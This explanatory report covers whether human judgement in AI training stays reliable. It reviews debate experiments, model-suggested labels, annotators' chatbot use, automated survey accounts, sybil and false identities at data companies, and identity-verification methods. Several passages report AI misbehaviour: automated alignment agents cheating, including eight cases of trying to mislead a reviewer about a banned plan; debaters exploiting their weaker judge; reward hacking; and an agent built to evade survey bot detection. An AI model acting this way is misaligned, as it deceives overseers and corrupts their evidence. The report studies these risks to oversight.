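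Studies of debate usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. In an influential 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer. Making the debaters more persuasive, without retraining them, improved the results further. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite effect with a single consultant, where judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and became less accurate. In a large set of tests by Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, the debaters didn't always have information hidden from the judge, and debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

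More recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct people who start with a mistaken belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 assess factual claims. Debate helped judges with mainstream views the most. When a consultant contradicted these judges' initial answer, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

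For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements instead of using hidden texts. The statements were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns each. The 507 human judges each chose a statement, read one debate or consultancy session, and then chose again.

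| Experiment | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Carro and colleagues, individual judges | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the second row, debate greatly improved the score by correcting mistaken beliefs, but it didn't make the judges reliable, as 57.6% is not a high score when there are only two options. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If the group was that small, the final score isn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

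Judges did best in groups with weighted voting, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on that statement rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the change was far from statistically significant.

Models made less dependable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that decline could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. This matters because a developer that wants millions of verdicts will have to get nearly all of them from models.

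Debate also gets harder to judge as the debaters improve. Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), measured how often a weaker system could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games: Mafia, debate, finding backdoors in code, and a wargame. They compared the players using Elo scores, the skill ratings used in chess. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap, but success declined in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

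Developers are also beginning to use debate in training. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues in which training with debate led to less reward hacking than training with ordinary AI feedback. They cite another experiment in which debaters trained on mathematics problems became more accurate but learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them.

Simpler aids have given disappointing results. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. They knew it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read arguments for both answers. The arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, and one group also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers,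 including the wrong ones.

### Approving a model's suggestions

Developers can also save effort by having a model suggest labels for people to approve or correct. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The annotators read quotes from community discussions in New York and Boston and marked the themes that applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people judged each quote. Some annotators saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama, either listed under the quote or already highlighted on the form. One version of the list included a note that the suggestions came from AI.

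The suggestions didn't save time. For the New York quotes, annotators took an average of 54 seconds without help and between 66 and 91 seconds with it. They also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions and said they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

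Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. When they saw GPT-4's labels, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, however the form presented them. The note about AI made no obvious difference. With suggestions, the theme "basing decisions on data" was applied to 19 of the 200 quotes, up from 4. A health department using these labels to find out why people got vaccinated could have reached a different conclusion.

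Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels as an answer key to test the models. They scored each model with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who worked unaided, and 0.79 against the labels of people who saw its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The scores rose because the answer key was closer to the models' answers, not because the models had improved.

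The themes were open to interpretation, and unaided annotators often disagreed, so some suggestions may have been better than what people would have chosen alone. The annotators were also crowd workers rather than experts. But a developer can't tell from the approvals which suggestions were good. All five annotators chose 8% of the suggested labels when they worked unaided, and 38% when the form had highlighted them in advance. Agreement appeared much stronger with highlighting because all five had been shown the same suggestions.

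Professionals at Meta did get faster on an easier task. Wang and colleagues gave 46 experienced annotators simple questions about comments on social media. For half of the annotators, the model's answers were already selected when it was confident in them. Those annotators spent 12% less time on each comment, or about 14% more comments an hour, and their accuracy stayed almost the same, at just over 96%. They took longer when they disagreed with the model, so they were presumably still reading. However, when annotators wrote answers to questions about images, those with an AI draft took 23% longer. Their answers were slightly more helpful on average but sometimes included things that the model had made up.

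When a person merely approves a model's suggestions, the resulting labels can look like human judgement while containing very little of it. Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and gets 750 right. A reviewer approves all the correct labels and 200 of the 250 wrong ones. The developer now has 950 labels that it can call human-verified, but only 79% of them are correct, compared with 75% before the review. To find out how often the model is wrong, the developer needs at least some people to judge the items before seeing the model's answers.

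### Are more human labels necessary?

There is a good case that developers already have enough human labels. Models are far cheaper than annotators, and studies find that AI feedback works about as well as human feedback for many comparisons. On some tasks, a model's labels are also hard to distinguish from a person's. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one member of a group of annotators with a model and measured whether the group's agreement changed. For film ratings, the model's labels were statistically equivalent to a person's. For PolitiFact, a dataset of fact-checked political claims, they couldn't establish equivalence.

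In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a small model with a known fault, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users rather than being truthful). The agents had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose training methods, test them on public benchmarks and try again. They couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model, and most of their methods used the small model's own outputs as training data.

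The best methods reduced all ten faults the study covered. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea did not affect their performance.

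In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it produced a set of roughly 2,400 examples, and training on them brought the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full training. By contrast, training Llama 2's chat model used more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

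These comparisons favour the agents. The researchers had one attempt each and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In the test on Claude Opus 4.8, the agent was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods.

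Even with that division of labour, the agents need few new human labels once somebody has defined the fault and found a way to measure it. It is unclear what happens with faults that nobody has defined or that the available measurements miss.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that those are the dangerous ones. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a set of test results shows that a model is safe to release. Training for human approval on such tasks removes only the errors that people notice.

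Models also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make or look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

Models that share training data, methods or weights are likely to share errors. If three judges each miss a fault 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only once in a thousand cases. If they are copies with the same blind spot, they all miss it 10% of the time, and their agreement adds nothing. Models from different companies can also be alike. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama scored 0.62 when GPT-4's labels served as the answer key, but only 0.44 when people's labels did. A developer using one model to check the other would have overestimated how well either matched human judgement.

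The same concern applies to the automated researchers. Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and inspected them for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most were harmless attempts to get a luckier score by resubmitting the same method, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases. People could get some idea of how many it missed by reading a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts without first seeing its verdicts.

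Bowkis and colleagues argue that models share errors but don't measure how often they do. Human judges aren't independent of one another either. The students in Wen's experiment took the same shortcuts, and Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers share biases. Running a program or waiting to see whether a prediction comes true can expose an error that every judge missed, so human judgement isn't the only way to reveal the errors that models share. Where no such test exists, though, people are the main source of evidence that doesn't come from another model.

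Developers therefore have little reason to collect millions more routine comparisons, but strong reason to protect a much smaller number of judgements, such as random audits, benchmark answer keys, and checks on other models' verdicts. These need people who can recognise the fault, work separately, and decide before they see a model's answer. If an annotator secretly pastes the task into a chatbot, the developer pays for a human judgement but receives another model's opinion.

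## How often are annotators not who or what they seem?

An annotator who secretly uses a chatbot is still a real person working under their own name. A developer can also unknowingly pay for a fully automated account, several accounts that belong to one person, or someone who uses another person's identity or claims qualifications they don't have. Researchers have measured chatbot use and automated accounts, mostly on websites where academics recruit survey participants. There are only clues about how often one person holds several accounts. The evidence of false identities at data companies comes mainly from journalists' interviews with former employees of one company, Mercor.

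### What each problem does to the data

Chatbot answers tend to resemble one another. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked Americans how drone operators should handle their personal data. The answers they suspected were from a chatbot had a median length of 31 words and covered four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest. Even so, the suspected chatbot answers were more alike in both wording and meaning. About 30% of the other answers said the data should be deleted, compared with 11% of the suspected chatbot answers.

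The developer doesn't know which model such answers came from. How much these answers matter depends on what the annotator asked the chatbot to do. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, distinguishes help with wording from help that shapes the answer itself. An annotator who only asks for grammar corrections still supplies the judgement.

An automated account supplies no human judgement at all, and one operator can run as many as the platform lets through.

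Sybil accounts pose as different people but belong to one person. Every answer may come from a human and even be correct, but the developer counts one opinion several times. If annotators are wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of three independent people is wrong 10.4% of the time. If one person runs all three accounts, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time, as it would be with three copies of one model, and the unanimous result makes the label look unusually reliable.

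An annotator who uses a false name may still label well, but the company is then showing confidential projects to a stranger and may be paying somebody it isn't allowed to pay. False qualifications are worse for the data, because developers hire experts for the tasks they can't easily check themselves. A choice between two diagnoses looks the same in the data whether or not the person who made it has medical training.

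A small share of coordinated labels can matter more than the same share of random errors, which partly cancel out.

### Real people who use chatbots

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers in language technology and related fields between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had paid crowd workers for free-text answers, often to train a model or evaluate its outputs. Forty-four of the 100 said they had seen AI-written answers.

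They relied mostly on impressions. Of the 44, 28 mentioned an AI-like style and 28 mentioned unusually fast completion. Fourteen had noticed that different workers gave very similar answers, and 14 had found leftover formatting marks, which are harder to explain in other ways. Five used detection software. Nine had better evidence because workers had told them.

Speed is a doubtful sign of chatbot use. In Xu and Malkin's experiment, the suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although that difference could be due to chance. Fast answers may still be worth excluding because they can indicate carelessness.

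The 44% is a share of researchers, not a rate of AI use among workers. A researcher who found one AI-written answer counts the same as one who found thousands. If only one answer in a thousand came from a chatbot, a researcher who had collected 580 answers would have a 44% chance of receiving at least one. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had seen AI-written answers, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting them. The figure could be too low, since researchers can't report AI answers they mistook for human ones. But Velutharambath and colleagues point out that researchers already worried about the problem were more likely to take part.

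Other studies have estimated how many workers use AI. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an old marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise a text, and estimated AI use from their writing and keystrokes. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) relied on self-reports from participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on both platforms in mid-2025 and flagged anyone who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it.

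Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, came closest to directly observing workers using AI to answer tasks. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, along with records of the workers' 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. When a worker had messaged ChatGPT during a task, an AI model classified whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of the answer. A researcher checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 88.

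| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers who used AI to summarise a text (estimate) | 33–46% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific participants who said they used AI for open-ended questions | 34% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk participants flagged in one survey | 83.7% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific participants flagged in the same survey | 8% |
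| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific workers who had ever used ChatGPT to answer part of a task | 68.4% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific submissions in which ChatGPT answered some part | 1.0% |

The last two rows describe the same people, who had made about 1,750 submissions each, so even someone who rarely used ChatGPT for work had many chances to use it at least once. A developer deciding how far to trust a batch of labels needs to know the share of submissions affected, but most published figures give the share of workers.

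The task also matters, because chatbots are very well suited to summarising text, which Xu and Malkin note isn't typical of survey research. Their own 8% is four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. They flagged one person out of 50 in a longer version of the survey, and nobody in a version that asked people not to use AI.

The 1% estimate is too low in one respect, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT use, and about three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. But they chose weekly ChatGPT users, which probably makes the estimate too high for Prolific as a whole. The classifying model can't have missed many cases in the ChatGPT data, because the workers messaged ChatGPT at all during only 1.76% of their submissions.

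The figure's implications for data companies are less clear. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on tasks that paid better and took longer, and companies like Mercor sell expert work that pays well and can take hours. So 1% looks more like a lower limit for expert annotation than a typical value, though Sehgal and colleagues studied one research platform and didn't test this.

Just 21 of the 408 workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions, or roughly 217 each, while the other 387 averaged fewer than seven over the whole period. Without those 21, the rate would have been 0.4%. A developer who could identify and remove such workers would solve most of the problem, but the usual measure of reliability, a worker's approval rate, doesn't identify them. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases the instructions had explicitly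 forbidden AI, and researchers paid all 60 workers anyway. Xu and Malkin admitted only people with an approval rate above 98%, and still flagged more than four in five of those on Mechanical Turk.

Even a modest share of AI answers can change a result. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI assistance in 10% of answers shrank the measured effect of a treatment from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. The effect fell by a tenth, as it would if the AI answers didn't respond to the treatment at all. In another simulation, an AI assistance rate of 4.4% inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points.

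### When the answer is only a click

Most of these estimates depend on text, and a preference comparison may not require annotators to write any. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that text detectors are unsuitable for multiple-choice labelling. They propose looking for suspicious patterns in the correlations between workers' answers instead.

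Workers do use chatbots for tasks that ask for choices, ratings or exact answers, which Sehgal and colleagues found in 52.6% of the assisted submissions. Prolific's optional detector for AI assistance screens only open-ended questions, so it would not have examined those answers. More than half of the assisted submissions also involved something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or an evaluation, which researchers ask about only to learn what a particular person thinks. The analysis grouped annotation tasks with attitudes and personal questions, so it has no separate rate for preference comparisons.

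Checking whether a worker agrees with other people doesn't reveal chatbot use either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI labels with those of human coders on texts from earlier research. The AI labels agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The experiment's 165 crowd workers, who couldn't copy and paste, agreed with the coders less than the AI labels did. A crowd worker who secretly switched to a chatbot would therefore probably look more reliable, and a developer that rewards agreement may be encouraging its annotators to switch.

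For some labels, such as the topic of a news article, the developer loses only money if an annotator uses a chatbot and the chatbot is right. The loss is greater for the small number of judgements that developers collect because they want a human's view rather than a model's, such as random audits and checks on another model's verdicts.

### Accounts with nobody behind them

Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself, and described it in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025). The agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to OODA Loop's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

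The experiment showed what an agent can do once somebody gives it a survey. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that this is much easier than surviving as a fake participant on a platform, where the agent would need a credible account and a long history without anomalies. It also objects that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can independently check the central claims. One of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. The distinction is still a good one, because an agent's success rate against detectors doesn't show how many agents are taking surveys.

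Two studies have estimated how often this happens, with very different results. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They classified 11% to 16% of respondents from Mechanical Turk as automated, and 1% or fewer from each of the other platforms. The automated respondents behaved more like old-fashioned bots than like AI agents.

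Their main test came from Prolific, where Gordon works. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that, in a trial, the test caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from only five agents, each of which took the survey 25 times. A differently designed agent might go undetected, particularly if its owner was trying to hide it.

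The other study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform. Some of those were certainly people, because 2.4% of people tested in person failed too. If that error rate held online and the tests caught every agent, agents would make up about 4% to 40% of participants. But people are probably more attentive in front of a researcher than at home, so the error rate online could be much higher. Some of those who failed may also have been people who pasted the questions into a chatbot.

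Researchers have blamed machines too quickly before. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper in which Webb and Tangney concluded that less than 3% of the responses to their questionnaire came from humans. Later papers attributed most of the bad answers to careless people. Gordon and colleagues likewise found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot use. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory, and found high quality on some platforms but not others.

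The measured rate of automated accounts therefore depends heavily on the platform and the test, and it is probably low for now on the better research platforms. These studies sampled survey participants, and a data company that interviews its applicants may attract fewer bots, or bots run by more determined people. Westwood argues, in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), that the technology to verify human participation already exists and only the will to use it is missing. Such verification would help against automated accounts, but the 408 workers in Sehgal's study were real people.

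### One person with several accounts

The best clue to how often this happens is an incidental finding by Xu and Malkin, who recorded participants' internet addresses. On Mechanical Turk, 20 of the 49 people who took the basic survey had closely related addresses, compared with nobody on Prolific. Those 20 people probably connected through the same part of a network.

Xu and Malkin say only that this may indicate coordination. The 20 participants could have been one person, a group working together, or strangers who used the same internet service. Even if all 20 were sybil accounts, a sample of 49 from one marketplace would not show how common such accounts are among annotators in general.

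CryptoSlate's *ZachXBT exposes North Korean IT workers operating 30 fake identities* describes a five-person team in software development that operated 30 false identities, according to records from one member's computer. The team had bought accounts on LinkedIn and on Upwork, where OpenAI found some of its InstructGPT annotators. If such a group took up annotation, an AI developer could receive labels that appeared to come from 30 unrelated people but reflected the opinions of at most five.

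### False identities at data companies

In April 2026, Forbes reported that some of Mercor's staff suspected North Korean operatives had worked for the company under stolen identities (*Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration*, published by Forbes Croatia as *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*). Five former employees told Forbes about security problems at the company and said the suspicion dated back to November 2024. Some of the suspected operatives had allegedly worked on projects for American AI developers, including Anthropic.

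According to Forbes, staff called these workers "NK" and considered them among the best at programming tasks. One source said they delivered excellent code and worked up to 80 hours a week. Those hours could also mean that several people were sharing an account. Mercor dismissed one of the first suspects, a trusted project manager, after its fraud-detection systems confirmed the suspicion.

If these accounts are accurate, the labels themselves may have been fine. People at Mercor worried that the operatives could have learned which kinds of data AI companies value most, information those companies treat as a trade secret. Mercor tested several identity-checking systems and set up an anti-fraud team. It now works with Persona, an identity verification company, and claims to have the leading detection systems in the industry.

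Forbes doesn't say how many workers were under suspicion, so the story gives no rate, even for Mercor, which has recruited about 50,000 experts. The claims come from former employees, and Forbes mentions a confirming check in only one case, the dismissal of the project manager.

Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, has investigated more than 320 incidents in which North Korean operatives got jobs as remote software developers. Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight*, a legal briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, cites an estimate that such schemes earn the North Korean government $800 million a year. In July 2026, the US State Department, the FBI and ten allied countries jointly warned about these schemes. A company that hires such a worker risks breaking sanctions law and losing data. These figures make the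 allegations about Mercor more plausible, but the incidents CrowdStrike investigated involved ordinary software jobs, and nobody has published a comparable count for annotators.

There is even less evidence about false qualifications. The closest example is the other fraud in the Forbes report, in which the manager of Mercor's Anthropic account recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Forbes reports that Anthropic didn't know. A Mercor spokesperson said that the company had recovered the money and that no customer had lost any.

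In Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, a former employee gives a version of the story that bears more directly on the data. According to the employee, the project needed computer scientists with PhD-level expertise, and the 23-year-old manager had his father do most of the work because his father was the only such expert he knew. The allegation comes from one person, and it implies that the father had at least some of the right knowledge. But if it is true, a client that had ordered the judgement of a group of specialists received mainly that of one man, picked by his son. Neither publication suggests that the father used a false name, so he would probably have passed an identity check.

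## What can an identity check prove about an annotator?

"Verified annotator" can mean several things, and a developer that pays for verification needs to know which of these claims it is getting:

- The account holder is a living human being.
- The account holder has no other account.
- The account holder has a particular legal identity.
- The account holder has a particular qualification.
- The account holder personally made this judgement, without undisclosed help.

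An annotator's name, whether they have only one account, their qualifications, and whether they do the work themselves are separate facts, and proving one often provides little evidence about the others. Someone can prove their name and run a second account under a cousin's name. A platform could establish that 300 accounts belong to 300 different people without learning their names. A radiologist with a real passport and medical degree can paste the scan into a chatbot instead of reading it.

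| Method | Human | No other account | Legal identity | Qualification | Own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and face comparison with a liveness check | Yes, on the day | Partly, if the platform rejects reused documents | Yes, on the day | No | No |
| Search of all enrolled faces | Only with a liveness check | Yes, within the database searched | No | No | No |
| Proof of personhood | Yes, at each check | Yes, for one issuer | No | No | No |
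| Verifiable credential | If the issuer checked | If the issuer checked and the annotator's pseudonym stays fixed | If the issuer checked | If the issuer checked | No |
| Signature on each judgement | No | No | No | No | No, only that somebody used the annotator's key |

Even the entries marked "yes" depend on the method working as intended.

### Documents and faces

In the most familiar check, an applicant photographs an identity document and then their own face. Software checks the document for signs of forgery, compares the face with the portrait on it, and runs a liveness check to make sure a living person is in front of the camera.

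Such checks vary a lot in strictness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines three identity assurance levels in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), and NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* set out what each involves. Level 1 requires one piece of evidence, and comparing faces is optional. An applicant can instead return a code sent to a phone number or address associated with the document. Level 2 requires two pieces of evidence, or one of the highest grade. When the check is remote, the applicant has to show that every piece belongs to them, for example through an automated face comparison or a video call with a trained agent. Level 3 takes place on site, with an agent in the room or watching through a kiosk that the provider controls. The provider keeps a biometric sample, and an agent in the room looks for putty or glue on the face or finger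 being sampled.

A data company could call its annotators "identity-verified" when some of them had only typed in a code from a text message. Level 2 also still allows codes sent by post, which NIST warns relatives and close associates can intercept, so a family that shares an annotation account could easily pass this check.

Remote face checks have become easier to fool. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Personhood credentials* that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a supposed driving licence, and that fraudsters can buy photographs of people holding up their passports. They recommended reconsidering how much to trust selfie checks without other evidence. NIST now requires providers to protect recorded video sessions against injected or altered video, and to train agents to spot manipulation and coercion.

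Even an identity check that nobody fools establishes only who was present at the time. Handshake AI, an annotation platform, may ask people to prove their identity, qualifications and location before they join a project, and to verify themselves again periodically. Its policy also requires that only the verified account holder do the work, but it lists this among the annotator's responsibilities, next to keeping passwords confidential. The platform can punish annotators for breaking that promise, but passing the earlier checks doesn't show that they have kept it.

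### Looking for the same person twice

The face comparison described above is one-to-one, meaning the software compares the applicant only with their own document. A platform can also reject a document number it already has on record, but this misses somebody who has two passports or borrows a relative's. To find those people, the platform has to compare each new face with every face it has enrolled.

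The number of possible mistakes grows with the number of comparisons. Let $f$ be the probability that the software wrongly matches two different people, and $N$ the number of enrolled faces. If the errors are independent, the probability that an honest newcomer matches at least one stranger is:

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

Suppose $f$ is one in a million. In a project with 300 annotators, the probability is 0.03%. On a platform with 900,000 registered people, the number Outlier advertises, it is 59%. The platform could require a closer match before flagging a duplicate, but it would then miss more real ones. It could also have staff investigate each match, but that requires more human review, which is already scarce. The errors also aren't fully independent, because relatives resemble each other.

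Checking for duplicates within one project is therefore much easier than checking a whole register. But a developer often buys from several data companies, which don't normally have each other's face data, so someone who works for two of them on the same project looks like two people. Sharing one large face database would solve that, but it would considerably reduce privacy, and some places legally restrict such searches.

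### Why uniqueness needs an issuer or a cost

John Douceur described the underlying problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which introduced the term. He considered a network in which participants know each other only through messages, so anyone who can send convincing messages under one name can also send them under two. If no central authority vouches for the participants, they can only test each other on something that one participant would struggle to do twice at once, such as solving a hard computation.

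These tests limit how many false identities a person can have in proportion to that person's resources. All identities also have to be tested at the same time, or the same computer can pass the test for one after another. Recommendations from existing members don't solve the problem, because once enough false identities have got in, they can recommend more.

Blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no central authority runs, rely on costs of this kind. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman) gives the example of Ethereum, where validating transactions requires a deposit of 32 units of its currency, so somebody with $32n$ units can have $n$ validators. That may be acceptable for a payment network, but a developer doesn't want to count an annotator's opinion thirty times because the annotator could afford thirty deposits. A fee would also be hardest on honest people in poor countries,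 as Adler and colleagues note about paid accounts in general, and it wouldn't stop a fraud that earns more than the fee.

The remaining option is a trusted issuer that can examine people outside the network and refuse to enrol the same person twice. Most of what follows depends on whether the issuer does both.

### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is meant to show that each account belongs to a different person, without necessarily identifying that person. An early proposal, *Proof-of-Personhood*, aimed to bind physical people to virtual identities while keeping them accountable but anonymous. Among later systems, Worldcoin's World ID scans people's irises, while Proof of Humanity asks for a video, a refundable deposit and a recommendation from an existing member, then gives other members several days to challenge the application.

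Adler and colleagues, a large group that included researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed a general version called a personhood credential. It relies on AI systems being unable, as they argue, to convincingly pass as people offline or to break modern cryptography. An issuer checks each person through a procedure that is at least partly offline, and the person can then use the credential online without repeating the check. The issuer doesn't have to collect biometrics. For example, a government could give one credential to each holder of a tax number.

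Their definition has two requirements. First, an issuer gives each person at most one credential and has some regular process, such as expiry or re-authentication, to limit the damage if people sell or lose theirs. Second, the holder uses a different pseudonym with each service, and neither the issuer nor other services can trace it back to the holder, even if they collude.

Each issuer limits a person to one credential, so if a developer accepts credentials from four issuers, the same annotator could open four accounts, each with a valid credential. The developer could accept only one issuer, but some people will be unable or unwilling to use it.

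People can also sell verifications they obtained legitimately. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports of sellers on Chinese social media offering World ID verifications from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, allegedly for $30 at one point. The iris scans behind these verifications could all have been genuine.

### Credentials that annotators carry

A verifiable credential lets one organisation check a fact and another rely on it. For example, a university (the issuer) signs a digital statement that an annotator has a doctorate in chemistry. The annotator (the holder) keeps the statement in a phone app, and a developer (the verifier) can later check the signature with the university's public key.

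The signature shows that the university made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but it adds no evidence that the statement is true. The same format can carry a passport office's finding, a data company's test result or a careless issuer's false claim. Even a real doctorate is evidence of past work, and its holder may be poor at grading chatbot answers.

The annotator may want to prove the doctorate without revealing their name. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, specify a way to do this, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9901. It works like this:

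1. The issuer takes each fact, such as a name or a degree, adds a random value called a salt, and computes a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the original but nobody can practically reverse.
2. The issuer signs a document containing the hashes and gives it to the annotator, together with the facts and salts.
3. The annotator sends the developer the signed document, plus the fact about the degree and its salt.
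4. The developer recomputes that hash and confirms that it appears in the signed document. The other hashes reveal nothing about the facts behind them.

The salts are needed because many facts are easy to guess. A century has only about 36,500 possible birthdates, so without a salt a developer could hash them all and see which one matched.

The specification has an optional protection called key binding, which prevents someone from presenting a copied credential unless they also have the annotator's private key. The issuer includes a public key in the credential, and the annotator has to sign a fresh challenge with the matching private key. If the annotator hands someone the unlocked phone that holds the key, the signature will look the same as if the annotator had signed.

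Issuers sometimes have to revoke a credential. One standard method is to publish a list in which one bit per credential shows whether it has been revoked, and the developer checks that list. Fett and colleagues warn that asking the issuer about a single credential could reveal where its holder is using it. Having every verifier download the whole list avoids most of this problem.

### The case for signed, portable identities

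Ontology, a company that sells identity technology, wants developers to attach credentials of this kind to every human judgement. Ontology's *The evaluator uniqueness primitive* presents this as a solution to sybil accounts, and its *When human oversight becomes a compliance requirement* presents it as a way to satisfy auditors.

Ontology's argument starts from how little a developer can currently prove about its annotators. Suppose an auditor asks whether the fifty accounts used to judge a model's answers belonged to fifty people or to five. The developer has worker numbers that mean nothing outside the data company's system and may disappear when the contract ends. Any logs belong to an organisation that can edit them. Ontology compares this with drug manufacturing, where an inspector expects batch records that identify qualified people, carry timestamps and reveal tampering, and would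 not accept the manufacturer's assurance in their place.

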